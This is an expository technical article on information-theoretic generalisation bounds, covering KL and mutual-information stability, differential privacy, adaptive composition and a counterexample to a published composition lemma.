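# Information-theoretic stability and generalisation bounds

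## Samples, populations and the dependence that causes overfitting

In statistics and machine learning, generalisation is the agreement between what an algorithm finds in a finite sample and what holds in the population the sample was drawn from. Overfitting is a failure of that agreement. Generalisation bounds limit how large the disagreement can be. One way to prove such a bound is to use quantities from information theory to measure how strongly the algorithm's output depends on its sample, and then show that weak dependence implies a small disagreement.

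Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, give a medical example. An algorithm receives patients' records, each with two biological markers and a label showing whether the patient has a disease, and returns a rule that predicts the disease from the markers. An intricate rule can classify every training record correctly and still fail on new patients, because it fits chance patterns in that one set of records. A simpler rule does slightly worse on the training records but better on new patients.

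Overfitting can also come from using the same data too often. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Kaggle's prediction contests, where entrants repeatedly submit models and see each one's score on a hidden test set. The organisers compute the final scores on a second, unused test set, and comparing the two sets of scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the first test set.

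Both examples concern new data from the same population. Patients in a high-altitude city, whose blood oxygen runs lower, would be a different population, and the bounds below do not cover that case.

### The set-up

Let $S=(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ be a sample of $n$ independent records from one unknown distribution $\mu$, the population. The algorithm is a random map that assigns each possible sample $s$ a probability distribution $P_{W|S=s}$ over outputs, and the output $W$ is a single draw from that distribution. If the algorithm is deterministic, each distribution puts all its weight on one output. $W$ can be a classifier, a vector of network weights, or the question an analyst chose after exploring the data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, treat this map as a communication channel with $S$ as input and $W$ as output,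 which lets one measure how much information $W$ contains about the sample.

A loss function $\ell(w,z)$ scores output $w$ on record $z$, with small values good. Two averages of it matter:

$$L_\mu(w)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(w,Z),\qquad L_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,Z_i).$$

$L_\mu(w)$ is the population risk and $L_S(w)$ the sample risk. Only the sample risk is computable, since nobody knows $\mu$. The generalisation gap is $L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)$, and the expected gap is

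$$\mathrm{gen}=\mathbb{E}\big(L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)\big),$$

where the expectation runs over the draw of the sample and the algorithm's own randomness. A positive gap means that the output looks better on the sample than it really is. Since $\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)=\mathbb{E}L_S(W)+\mathrm{gen}$, a small gap is worth little by itself. An algorithm that ignores its data has an expected gap of zero and may well be useless.

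The same setup covers statistical queries. Here the output is a function $\psi$ with values between 0 and 1, the "loss" is $\psi(z)$, and $L_\mu(\psi)$ is the population mean the analyst wants to know. Overestimating this mean is as bad as underestimating it.

Bounds on the expected gap, the expected absolute gap and the tail probability give different guarantees. Positive and negative gaps cancel in the expected gap, so if the gap is $+0.3$ half the time and $-0.3$ the other half, the expected gap is zero, while the expected absolute gap, $\mathbb{E}|L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)|$, is 0.3. A bound on the tail probability, $\Pr(|L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)|>\alpha)$, limits how often a sample produces a gap larger than $\alpha$ in either direction. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) observe in their monograph *Generalization Bounds* that working with averages simplifies the derivations, but that a high-probability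 guarantee is arguably more useful to someone with a single training set.

### Why looking at the sample creates a gap

Two predictors both guess at random, so each errs on each record with probability 1/2, independently of everything else. An analyst has four records to compare them on. If the analyst picks one predictor in advance or by tossing a coin, its expected sample error and its population error are both 1/2, so the expected gap between them is zero.

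Now suppose the analyst picks whichever predictor made fewer errors on the four records, tossing a coin for ties. The smaller of the two error counts averages about 1.45 out of 4, so the expected sample error of the chosen predictor is 0.363. Its population error is still 0.5. The expected gap of 0.137 comes entirely from the selection, since each sample average, taken alone, was an unbiased estimate.

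The algebra shows where the two cases part. For a $W$ with finitely many values,

$$\mathbb{E}L_S(W)=\sum_w \Pr(W=w)\,\mathbb{E}\big(L_S(w)\mid W=w\big).$$

If $W$ is independent of $S$, conditioning on $W=w$ does not change the distribution of $S$, so the inner expectation equals $L_\mu(w)$ and the sum is $\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)$. If $W$ depends on $S$, the inner expectation can differ from $L_\mu(w)$, because the samples that lead to the choice of $w$ tend to be ones on which $w$ happened to do well.

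Dependence varies in degree, as an example in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) shows. An analyst has $m$ independent estimates, each normal with true mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports the largest. The average reported value is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$, and it approaches that bound as $m$ grows. With a thousand estimates the bound is $3.7\sigma$. If the analyst instead reports one of the top $m_0$ at random, the bound drops to $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(m/m_0)}$, which is $2.1\sigma$ for the top hundred of a thousand.

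There is also an exact way to write the expected gap one record at a time. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved it for algorithms that ignore the order of their records. Draw a fresh record $Z'$ from the population, and let $W^{(i)}$ be the output after $Z'$ has replaced $Z_i$ in the sample. Then, for any $i$,

$$\mathrm{gen}=\mathbb{E}\big(\ell(W,Z')-\ell(W^{(i)},Z')\big).$$

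The proof works by renaming records. The pair $(W^{(i)},Z')$ has the same distribution as the pair $(W,Z_i)$, because in both the record belongs to the sample that produced the output. So the expected gap is the expected loss on a record left out of the sample minus the expected loss on a record included in it. In the two-predictor example these losses are 0.5 and 0.363. If the loss is bounded and swapping one record barely changes the output distribution, the expected gap must be small, which is why stability is the natural thing to measure.

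Low dependence implies a small generalisation gap, but the converse is false. An algorithm could copy the first record in its sample into a part of $W$ that does not affect the loss. The output would then depend heavily on the sample, but the gap would be unchanged. A bound based on dependence can therefore be much larger than the true gap, though never smaller.

### Measures of difference and dependence

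The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the average, under $P$, of the log ratio of their probabilities or densities:

$$D(P\|Q)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\ln\frac{P(X)}{Q(X)}.$$

The logarithm is natural and the unit is the nat; one bit is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ nats. The divergence is zero when $P=Q$ and positive otherwise. The divergence of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 from a fair coin is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.368$. Reversing the order gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance. It is infinite whenever $P$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under $Q$. For example, a fair coin has infinite divergence from a coin that always lands heads, while the reverse divergence is $\ln 2$.

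Total variation distance is the largest disagreement between $P$ and $Q$ over the probability of any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_E|P(E)-Q(E)|.$$

The total variation distance between the same two coins is 0.4. This distance is symmetric and never exceeds 1. If a function, such as a loss, takes values between 0 and 1, its averages under $P$ and under $Q$ differ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$.

Mutual information applies KL divergence to the question of dependence. It compares the joint distribution of sample and output with what the joint distribution would be if the two were independent:

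$$I(S;W)=D(P_{S,W}\,\|\,P_S\times P_W)=\mathbb{E}_S\,D(P_{W|S}\,\|\,P_W).$$

The right-hand form is usually easier to interpret. It is the average divergence between the output distribution on the actual sample and the output distribution pooled over all samples. It is zero exactly when $S$ and $W$ are independent. In the two-predictor example, $W$ has two equally likely values, and the sample determines which one unless there is a tie. Ties have probability 70/256, so $I(S;W)=(1-70/256)\ln 2\approx 0.504$ nats. Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y|Z)$, is the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ with $Z$ fixed, averaged over the values of $Z$.

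One practical obstacle is that $P_W$ averages over the unknown population, so its formula is rarely available. The way round it is to substitute any distribution $Q$ that does not depend on the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,D(P_{W|S}\|Q)=I(S;W)+D(P_W\|Q)\ \ge\ I(S;W).$$

A convenient $Q$ thus gives an upper bound, and the pooled distribution $P_W$ gives the smallest one. Feldman and Steinke (2017) use this minimising property in the central step of their proof in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*.

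Dependence alone does not fix the size of the error, since the loss might swing over an enormous range. The usual way to limit it is the subgaussian condition. A random variable $X$ is $\sigma$-subgaussian if, for every real $\lambda$,

$$\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}X)}\le \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

A normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ meets this condition with equality, so the condition requires tails no heavier than those of a normal variable. Any variable confined to an interval of length $r$ is $r/2$-subgaussian, so an error that is 0 or 1 is $1/2$-subgaussian. For example, if the error is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and $\lambda=2$, the expectation $\mathbb{E}\,e^{2(X-1/2)}$ is about 1.543, below the permitted $e^{1/2}\approx1.649$.

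The average of $n$ independent $\sigma$-subgaussian variables with a common distribution is $\sigma/\sqrt n$-subgaussian, and it exceeds its mean by $t$ with probability at most $e^{-nt^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. With a hundred records, a 0-or-1 loss and $t=0.1$, the bound is $e^{-2}\approx0.135$. The bound holds for one fixed $w$, and applying it to a $W$ chosen from the same records would repeat the mistake made with the two predictors. The range-based rule sets $\sigma=1/2$ for a 0-or-1 loss, which is crude when errors are rare. An error that occurs on one record in a hundred has a standard deviation of about 0.1.

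### Two normal distributions with the same variance

Adding normal noise to an answer is the simplest way to make an algorithm's output depend less on its sample, so one KL calculation recurs constantly. Let $P$ be normal with mean $a$ and variance $v$, and $Q$ normal with mean $b$ and the same variance. The normalising constants cancel in the ratio, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\frac{(x-b)^2-(x-a)^2}{2v}=\frac{2x(a-b)+b^2-a^2}{2v}.$$

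Under $P$ the average of $x$ is $a$. Substituting it gives $2a(a-b)+b^2-a^2=(a-b)^2$ in the numerator, and so

$$D(P\|Q)=\frac{(a-b)^2}{2v}.$$

When the variances are equal, the divergence is proportional to the square of the distance between the means, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ does not change it. If $Q$ has a different variance $u$, the divergence becomes $(a-b)^2/(2u)+\tfrac12\big(v/u-1-\ln(v/u)\big)$, where the second term is zero when $u=v$.

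The formula connects at once to stability. Call an algorithm $\kappa$-KL stable if, for any two samples $s$ and $s'$ that differ in a single record,

$$D(P_{W|S=s}\,\|\,P_{W|S=s'})\le\kappa.$$

Suppose the algorithm reports the sample mean of a fixed function with values between 0 and 1, plus normal noise of variance $v$. Replacing one record moves the sample mean by at most $1/n$, so the algorithm is $\kappa$-KL stable with $\kappa=1/(2n^2v)$. For a thousand records and noise of standard deviation 0.02, $\kappa=0.00125$ nats.

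### Chain rule, data processing and Pinsker's inequality

The chain rule says that the divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence between their first parts plus the average divergence between their second parts once the first is known:

$$D(P_{XY}\|Q_{XY})=D(P_X\|Q_X)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_X}D(P_{Y|X=x}\|Q_{Y|X=x}).$$

If the noisy algorithm above answers a hundred questions in turn, each question may depend on the earlier answers. Given those answers, the next one still adds at most 0.00125, so the whole transcript has $\kappa$ of at most 0.125. Mutual information has its own version, $I(X,Y;Z)=I(X;Z)+I(Y;Z|X)$. Applied repeatedly to a sample, it splits the total into contributions from single records:

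$$I(S;W)=\sum_{i=1}^n I(W;Z_i\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{i-1}).$$

The data processing inequality says that further computation cannot increase a divergence. If the same map, random or not, turns $P_X$ into $P_Y$ and $Q_X$ into $Q_Y$, then $D(P_Y\|Q_Y)\le D(P_X\|Q_X)$. For example, two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1 and 0 have divergence 0.5. If only the sign of the draw is reported, the divergence falls to about 0.256. Similarly, if an algorithm outputs $W$ and $V$ is computed from $W$ without further access to $S$, then $I(S;V)\le I(S;W)$, whether a program or a determined analyst computes $V$.

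Pinsker's inequality converts KL divergence into total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\|Q)}.$$

For the 0.9 coin against the fair one, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.429, and the true total variation is 0.4. Adding divergences before applying the inequality gives a tighter bound than applying it to each one separately. Each of the hundred noisy answers has a total variation bound of $\sqrt{0.00125/2}=0.025$, and adding a hundred of those gives 2.5, which is vacuous because total variation never exceeds 1. Adding the divergences first and converting once gives $\sqrt{0.125/2}=0.25$. Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous once the divergence reaches 2. Hellström and colleagues list an alternative due to Bretagnolle and Huber, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{1-e^{-D(P\|Q)}}$, which stays below 1 for every finite divergence.

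### Notation and a short history

The symbols $S$, $W$, $n$ and $\kappa$ keep these meanings throughout, and all information is in nats. The original papers use $\varepsilon$ in different ways, which matters when checking constants against them. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, call an algorithm $\varepsilon$-KL stable when the divergence is at most $2\varepsilon^2$, so that Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by exactly $\varepsilon$. Feldman and Steinke use the same phrase for a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$. Xu and Raginsky use $\varepsilon$ for an upper limit on the total $I(S;W)$. Russo and Zou define bias as sample value minus true value, which reverses the sign used here.

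In the 1970s, Rogers, Wagner and Devroye obtained the first results linking error to the effect of changing the training set, for methods such as nearest neighbours. In 2002 Bousquet and Elisseeff defined uniform stability, which requires that removing any one record change the loss at any point by at most $\beta$. Dwork and colleagues began the general study of adaptive data analysis in 2014. They objected that the older stability notions could fail under post-processing or when one analysis followed another, and turned to differential privacy, which constrains the whole output distribution. In 2015 and 2016 Bassily and colleagues sharpened Dwork and colleagues' result and added the weaker KL and total variation conditions. Russo and Zou bounded bias by mutual information, which depends on the actual population rather than the worst case. In 2016 Raginsky and four co-authors gave bounds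 based on the information the output carries about one record given the others, and in 2017 Xu and Raginsky extended Russo and Zou's result to infinite sets of outputs. Feldman and Steinke, in a paper for a 2018 conference, connected the two lines of work by showing that a KL condition averaged over records limits mutual information. They remarked that the mutual-information researchers had apparently overlooked the direct connection between their results and PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s and compare an algorithm's output distribution with one fixed before seeing the data. Hellström and colleagues credit Russo and Zou with noticing at least the resemblance. The 2021 book chapter *Information-Theoretic Stability and Generalization* presents several of the measures together, along with counterparts that use total variation in place of KL divergence.

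## Choosing a measure of stability

Every stability measure limits how far an algorithm's output can shift when its sample changes slightly. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give a general template, which uses a measure of difference between distributions, such as total variation, KL divergence or Wasserstein distance, and requires the output distributions on any two neighbouring samples to differ by less than a fixed amount. Several measures in use relax this template by averaging over records, outputs or whole samples. Averaging makes a condition easier to meet, but with some kinds of averaging, a sequence of stable steps is no longer guaranteed to be stable as a whole, and this guarantee is the property an analyst needs most.

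Two samples $s$ and $s'$ are neighbours if they differ in one record. We write $s_{-i}$ for $s$ with record $i$ removed, and $M(s)$ for the output distribution $P_{W|S=s}$.

### Conditions on every pair of neighbours

Uniform stability, from Bousquet and Elisseeff, looks only at the loss. For a deterministic algorithm with output $w(s)$ it requires

$$|\ell(w(s),z)-\ell(w(s_{-i}),z)|\le\beta\qquad\text{for all } s,\ i \text{ and } z.$$

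Replacing record $i$ then changes the loss by at most $2\beta$, because removing that record from either sample leaves the same $s_{-i}$. The condition must hold for every sample, record and test point, and it does not depend on the population.

Post-processing can destroy stability when stability is measured by the change in loss. Suppose each record is a single bit, the algorithm reports the exact sample mean $w$, and the loss at a point $z$ is $(w-z)^2$. Replacing one record changes the mean by at most $1/n$ and the loss by at most $2/n$, so the algorithm is very stable. But suppose an analyst then multiplies the reported mean by $n$ and predicts 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. Replacing one 0 by a 1 flips the prediction and changes the loss at every point by 1.

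The remaining worst-case conditions avoid this by constraining the whole output distribution. For all neighbours $s$ and $s'$, and all events $E$, they require:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total-variation stability:}\quad & \mathrm{TV}(M(s),M(s'))\le\eta,\\
\kappa\text{-KL stability:}\quad & D(M(s)\|M(s'))\le\kappa,\\
\text{max-KL stability:}\quad & \Pr(M(s)\in E)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(M(s')\in E)+\delta.
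\end{aligned}$$

Bassily and colleagues call $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy "max-KL stability" to emphasise its link with other notions of algorithmic stability. They note that stable algorithms are useful even when the data are not about people. When $\delta=0$, the condition is called pure differential privacy.

Post-processing the output preserves all three conditions with the same constants. For KL divergence and total variation, this follows from the data processing inequality. For max-KL stability, the event that $f(W)$ lands in $E$ is also an event about $W$, so the original condition covers any fixed function $f$. It also covers a random $f$, which is a mixture of fixed functions. The exact sample mean fails all three conditions because it is deterministic and can change between neighbouring datasets, which makes the total variation 1 and the KL divergence infinite. An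 algorithm whose output depends on the data must therefore randomise to satisfy the conditions.

The two conventions for "$\varepsilon$-KL stable" are easy to mix up. Bassily and colleagues set the divergence limit $\kappa$ to $2\varepsilon^2$, while Feldman and Steinke set it to $\varepsilon$. A "0.1-KL stable" algorithm therefore has $\kappa=0.02$ under the first convention and $\kappa=0.1$ under the second, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by 0.1 and 0.224 respectively. In both cases, $\kappa$ adds across steps, so $k$ equally stable steps multiply $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt k$ in the first case and by $k$ in the second.

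### Conditions that average

Feldman and Steinke's average leave-one-out KL (ALKL) stability keeps the worst case over samples but averages over the records. An algorithm that accepts samples of size $n$ and $n-1$ is $\varepsilon$-ALKL stable if, for every $s$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D(M(s)\|M(s_{-i}))\le\varepsilon.$$

A weaker form replaces $M(s_{-i})$ with $M_i(s_{-i})$, where $M_1,\dots,M_n$ are any comparison algorithms, one for each position. They are needed only for the proof. Every result below holds for the weaker form, which also covers algorithms that accept only samples of size $n$.

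The two forms can differ greatly. Suppose an algorithm outputs the bit in its first record. Let $M_1$ toss a fair coin, and let every other $M_i$ copy the first record. The divergence is then $\ln 2$ for the first record and zero for the rest, so the algorithm is $(\ln 2)/n$-ALKL stable. Under the stricter form, a single algorithm has to handle every shortened sample without knowing which record is missing, and no such algorithm brings the average close to $(\ln 2)/n$.

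Averaging over records gives a smaller value than taking the worst case when most records have little effect on the output. In the earlier example, an algorithm with a thousand records reported a sample mean with normal noise of standard deviation 0.02, which gave $\kappa=0.00125$. If the function equals 1 on ten of the records and 0 on the others, removing one of the ten moves the mean about a hundred times as far as removing one of the others. The ALKL average is then about 0.0000124, a hundredth of the worst-case figure.

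Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, average over samples as well. They start from pure differential privacy, which limits the log ratio of output probabilities for every pair of neighbours and every output. Averaging over outputs instead of taking the largest ratio gives KL stability. Averaging over the pairs too gives on-average KL-privacy:

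$$\mathbb{E}\,D(M(S)\|M(S^{(1)}))\le\varepsilon,$$

where $S$ comes from the population and $S^{(1)}$ is $S$ with a fresh draw in place of its first record. The value depends on the population, and an algorithm can do well on one population and badly on another. For algorithms that sample from a Gibbs distribution built from the same loss (one that gives output $w$ a probability proportional to $e^{-n L_S(w)}$ times a fixed weight), it equals the expected gap exactly.

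In their simulations, the on-average figure was orders of magnitude below the differential-privacy figure, both for an algorithm that releases a noisy mean and for a small linear regression. The mean was taken over 100 draws from a normal distribution truncated at $-2$ and 2. The worst-case analysis has to allow for two samples whose means differ by 4, whereas the means of two typical samples differ by about 0.1.

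Erasure mutual information also depends on the population. Raginsky and four co-authors introduced it in *Information-theoretic analysis of stability and bias of learning algorithms* (2016). It is the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^n I(W;Z_i\mid Z_{-i}),\qquad S\sim\mu^n,$$

where $Z_{-i}$ stands for all records except $Z_i$. Each term is the average divergence between $M(S)$ and the output distribution that results from erasing record $i$ and drawing it again from $\mu$.

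Feldman and Steinke took this sum, divided it by $n$, and made one change that turns out to be decisive. Their mutual-information (MI) stability requires

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n I(W;Z_i\mid Z_{-i})\le\varepsilon$$

for every distribution of the whole sample, including distributions under which the records depend on each other. Xu and Raginsky draw a milder version of this distinction for the total $I(S;W)$: they call an algorithm $(\varepsilon,\mu)$-stable if the limit holds for one population $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$-stable if it holds for all of them, but the records stay independent in both cases. There is also a variant that limits each record's term separately, called mutual-information differential privacy. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) notes that it implies Feldman and Steinke's condition with the same $\varepsilon$.

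### Which condition implies which

Pure $\varepsilon$-differential privacy implies $\kappa$-KL stability with $\kappa=\varepsilon^2/2$. The proof is short. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the output distributions on two neighbours and let $u=P(x)/Q(x)$. Applying the privacy condition in both directions keeps $u$ between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. The average of $u$ under $Q$ is 1, and $D(P\|Q)$ is the average of $u\ln u$ under $Q$. Since $u\ln u$ is convex, it lies below the straight line that joins its values at the two endpoints. The average of a straight line is its value at the average of $u$, so evaluating the line at $u=1$ gives

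$$D(P\|Q)\le\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}=\varepsilon\tanh\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

An algorithm that reports one person's bit truthfully with probability $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ attains the middle expression exactly, so the bound can be improved only slightly. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the bound is $\kappa=0.005$. Bassily and colleagues state the looser bound $2\varepsilon^2$ for $\varepsilon\le1$, which gives 0.02. Both are correct, but a proof that uses theirs has a value of $\kappa$ four times larger than necessary.

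When $\delta$ is positive, max-KL stability no longer implies KL stability. An algorithm that publishes its first record with probability $\delta$, and otherwise outputs nothing, is $(0,\delta)$-max-KL stable. Replacing that record makes a previously possible output impossible, so the KL divergence is infinite however small $\delta$ is. Max-KL stability still implies total-variation stability, and for $\varepsilon\le1$ Bassily and colleagues show that the parameter is $2\varepsilon+\delta$. In the other direction, $\kappa$-KL stability implies total-variation stability with $\eta=\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, which is the same as max-KL stability with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. For $\kappa=0.00125$ that $\delta$ is 0.025, much too large for a serious privacy guarantee. Total-variation stability limits the change in expected loss at any point to $\eta$, provided the loss lies between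 0 and 1.

KL stability also implies ALKL stability with the same constant. Let $M_i$ put a fixed, arbitrary record $x_0$ into the empty position $i$ and then run $M$. The padded sample differs from $s$ in at most one record, so each divergence is at most $\kappa$, and so is their average. The converse fails because the algorithm that copies its first record's bit is $(\ln2)/n$-ALKL stable but has infinite $\kappa$. For a single record, ALKL stability only guarantees a leave-one-out divergence of at most $n\varepsilon$. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each of two samples that differ in that record, and then the triangle inequality, gives total-variation stability with $\eta=\sqrt{2n\varepsilon}$, which is often vacuous.

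ALKL stability then implies MI stability, again with the same constant. Given the other records, $I(W;Z_i\mid Z_{-i})$ is the average divergence of $M(S)$ from its own pooled distribution. The pooled distribution minimises that average, so putting $M_i(Z_{-i})$ in its place can only increase it:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n I(W;Z_i\mid Z_{-i})\le\mathbb{E}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D(M(S)\|M_i(S_{-i}))\le\varepsilon.$$

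This argument does not require the records to be independent, so erasure mutual information is at most $n\varepsilon$ for every population. On-average KL-privacy implies the same bound by the same minimising property, but only for the population in its definition and for algorithms that ignore the order of their records.

For independent records, erasure mutual information is at least as large as the ordinary $I(S;W)$. The chain rule splits $I(S;W)$ into terms $I(W;Z_i\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{i-1})$. Conditioning on the later records as well can only raise each term, since they are independent of $Z_i$. So the whole sequence, for an algorithm with pure $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, reads

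$$I(S;W)\le\sum_{i=1}^n I(W;Z_i\mid Z_{-i})\le n\kappa\le\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2},$$

or at most 5 nats for a thousand records and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The first inequality can be very loose. If $W$ is the parity of $n$ fair bits, $I(S;W)$ is $\ln 2$, yet each bit decides the parity once the others are known, and the erasure sum is $n\ln2$. If the records depend on each other, the inequality can even reverse. When all records are copies of one bit, no record adds anything to the others and the erasure sum is zero, although $W$ may reveal the bit completely.

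### Adaptive composition

Suppose an analyst runs $M_1$ on the sample, sees its output $y$, and then runs an algorithm $M_2(y,\cdot)$ on the same sample. Feldman and Steinke show that if $M_1$ is $\varepsilon_1$-ALKL stable and $M_2(y,\cdot)$ is $\varepsilon_2$-ALKL stable for every $y$, then the combined algorithm that returns both outputs is $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$-ALKL stable.

Fix a sample $s$, and let $M_{1,i}$ and $M_{2,i}$ be the comparison algorithms for record $i$. By the chain rule, the divergence between the pair of outputs on $s$ and the comparison pair on $s_{-i}$ is

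$$D(M_1(s)\|M_{1,i}(s_{-i}))+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M_1(s)}D(M_2(y,s)\|M_{2,i}(y,s_{-i})).$$

Average over $i$. The first terms average to at most $\varepsilon_1$. In the second part $y$ always comes from $M_1(s)$, whichever record is missing, so the average over $i$ can move inside the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M_1(s)}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D(M_2(y,s)\|M_{2,i}(y,s_{-i}))\Big]\le\varepsilon_2.$$

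The bracket is at most $\varepsilon_2$ for every $y$ and every $s$, so this bound holds even if $y$ contains an unusual amount of information about $s$. Repeating the argument extends the rule to $k$ steps. The same argument without the averages proves the rule for $\kappa$-KL stability.

Interactive sessions do not need a separate notion of stability. Bassily and colleagues treat the mechanism and the analyst as one algorithm that outputs the full transcript of questions and answers, and they require this algorithm to be stable for every possible analyst. Because the analyst sees only earlier answers, choosing the next question is post-processing and does not increase the divergence.

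The other worst-case conditions compose at different rates. Total-variation bounds add, so $k$ steps with a bound of $\eta$ each have a total bound of $k\eta$. For max-KL stability, the parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ grow to roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt k$ and $\delta k$ after $k$ steps, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Feldman and Steinke considered averaging the parameters of differential privacy over records, as ALKL stability averages divergences, but report that the resulting notion does not appear to compose adaptively.

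### Why independence is not enough

Two records that are independent fair coin tosses become dependent once an analyst learns from an output whether they match, because each record then determines the other. In general, once the analyst has seen an output $y$, the second algorithm has to be stable under the distribution of $S$ given $y$, which need not be a product of separate record distributions.

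This is why Feldman and Steinke let MI stability range over all distributions of the sample. The chain rule gives

$$I(Y_1,Y_2;Z_i\mid Z_{-i})=I(Y_1;Z_i\mid Z_{-i})+I(Y_2;Z_i\mid Z_{-i},Y_1),$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the two outputs. The last term is an average over the values $y$ of $Y_1$, each with its own conditional distribution of $S$. A condition that holds for every distribution of $S$ covers all of them, and the two constants add. A condition restricted to independent records may cover none.

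Adding up ordinary mutual information directly runs into the same difficulty. Feldman and Steinke give the example of a query whose sample mean is 0 or 1 with equal probability because the records all agree. After normal noise of variance 1 is added, the answer still reveals about 0.11 nats of information. If the records are independent and $n=1000$, the same noisy answer reveals at most $1/(2n)=0.0005$ nats.

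Wang and colleagues nevertheless state an adaptive composition lemma for on-average KL-privacy, while Feldman and Steinke write that the definition does not compose. Feldman and Steinke are right, as a small construction shows. Let each of 1,000 records hold a serial number, drawn uniformly from a billion possibilities, and a fair bit. The two algorithms are:

- $M_1$ outputs, with probability 1/2, the serial number of a randomly chosen record, and otherwise a random number from the same billion.
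- $M_2$ receives a number $h$. If $h$ is the serial number of some record in the sample, it reports the parity of all the bits, correctly with probability 0.9. If not, it tosses a fair coin.

The on-average KL-privacy of $M_1$ is about 0.007. For any fixed $h$, that of $M_2$ is below 0.000002, because a random sample almost never contains $h$. According to the lemma, the on-average KL-privacy of running both should be about 0.007, but it is at least 0.43. This is because $M_1$ passes $M_2$ a serial number from the sample at least half the time. A fresh record then changes the parity with probability 1/2, and when it does, the divergence is $0.8\ln9\approx1.76$.

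The proof in Wang and colleagues' appendix is wrong because it takes the worst value of $h$ for each sample before averaging over samples. The assumption only bounds the average over samples for each fixed $h$, which can be far smaller. It is far smaller in this example because each value of $h$ is bad for very few samples, even though every sample has a thousand bad values. Erasure mutual information fails on the same example, where the separate sums are at most 7 nats and 0.002 nats but the joint sum is above 180 nats.

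Another response is to define stability using the conditional distribution. *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity* (2021) defines Bayes stability, which requires a query's mean under the population to be close to its mean under the posterior, the distribution of the data given the outputs so far. The difference between the two means is the covariance between the query's value on a record and a Bayes factor, the factor by which the outputs make that record more or less likely. A query therefore overfits to the extent that it depends on the same features of the records as the earlier answers.

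### Stability without privacy

ALKL stability is a poor privacy guarantee. The algorithm that publishes the first record's bit has an ALKL constant of 0.0007 when $n$ is 1,000, yet it exposes one person completely. As Feldman and Steinke note, the average does not distinguish good protection for everyone from excellent protection for $n-1$ people and terrible protection for the last. This hardly matters for generalisation, since one record contributes only $1/n$ of a sample average.

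Wang and colleagues present their averaged condition as a form of privacy. They argue that worst-case guarantees often require very heavy noise because of peculiar data sets that rarely occur, and that it is still useful to know how well an algorithm protects a typical person. Their condition does measure this, but it offers little to someone with an unusual record, who is often the person most at risk. KL stability is safer because it covers every record. It still averages over outputs, however, so a rare output may reveal a lot.

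### The Bayesian stability zoo

In *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023) classify stability conditions by comparing $M(S)$ with a prior, a distribution over outputs fixed before seeing the data, rather than by comparing neighbouring samples. One family of conditions requires the same prior for every population, while the other allows the prior to depend on the population.

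Their "KL-stability" is a third meaning of the term. It requires the divergence $D(M(S)\|Q)$ from the prior $Q$ to grow more slowly than $n$, with probability approaching 1. A divergence of 20 nats on a thousand records would be quite good by this standard, whereas $\kappa=20$ would be useless.

In this classification, two stability conditions are weakly equivalent if exactly the same classes of prediction rules are learnable under each. A class is learnable here if some algorithm's expected population error tends to zero on every population that some rule in the class labels perfectly. Moran and colleagues prove that pure differential privacy is weakly equivalent to KL-stability with a single prior. They also collect earlier results showing that approximate differential privacy ($\delta>0$) is weakly equivalent to KL-stability with a prior for each population, and to $I(S;W)$ growing more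 slowly than $n$. If the set of possible data points is countable, this second group also includes a total-variation version and replicability, which requires that two runs on fresh samples, sharing their random bits, often return the same output.

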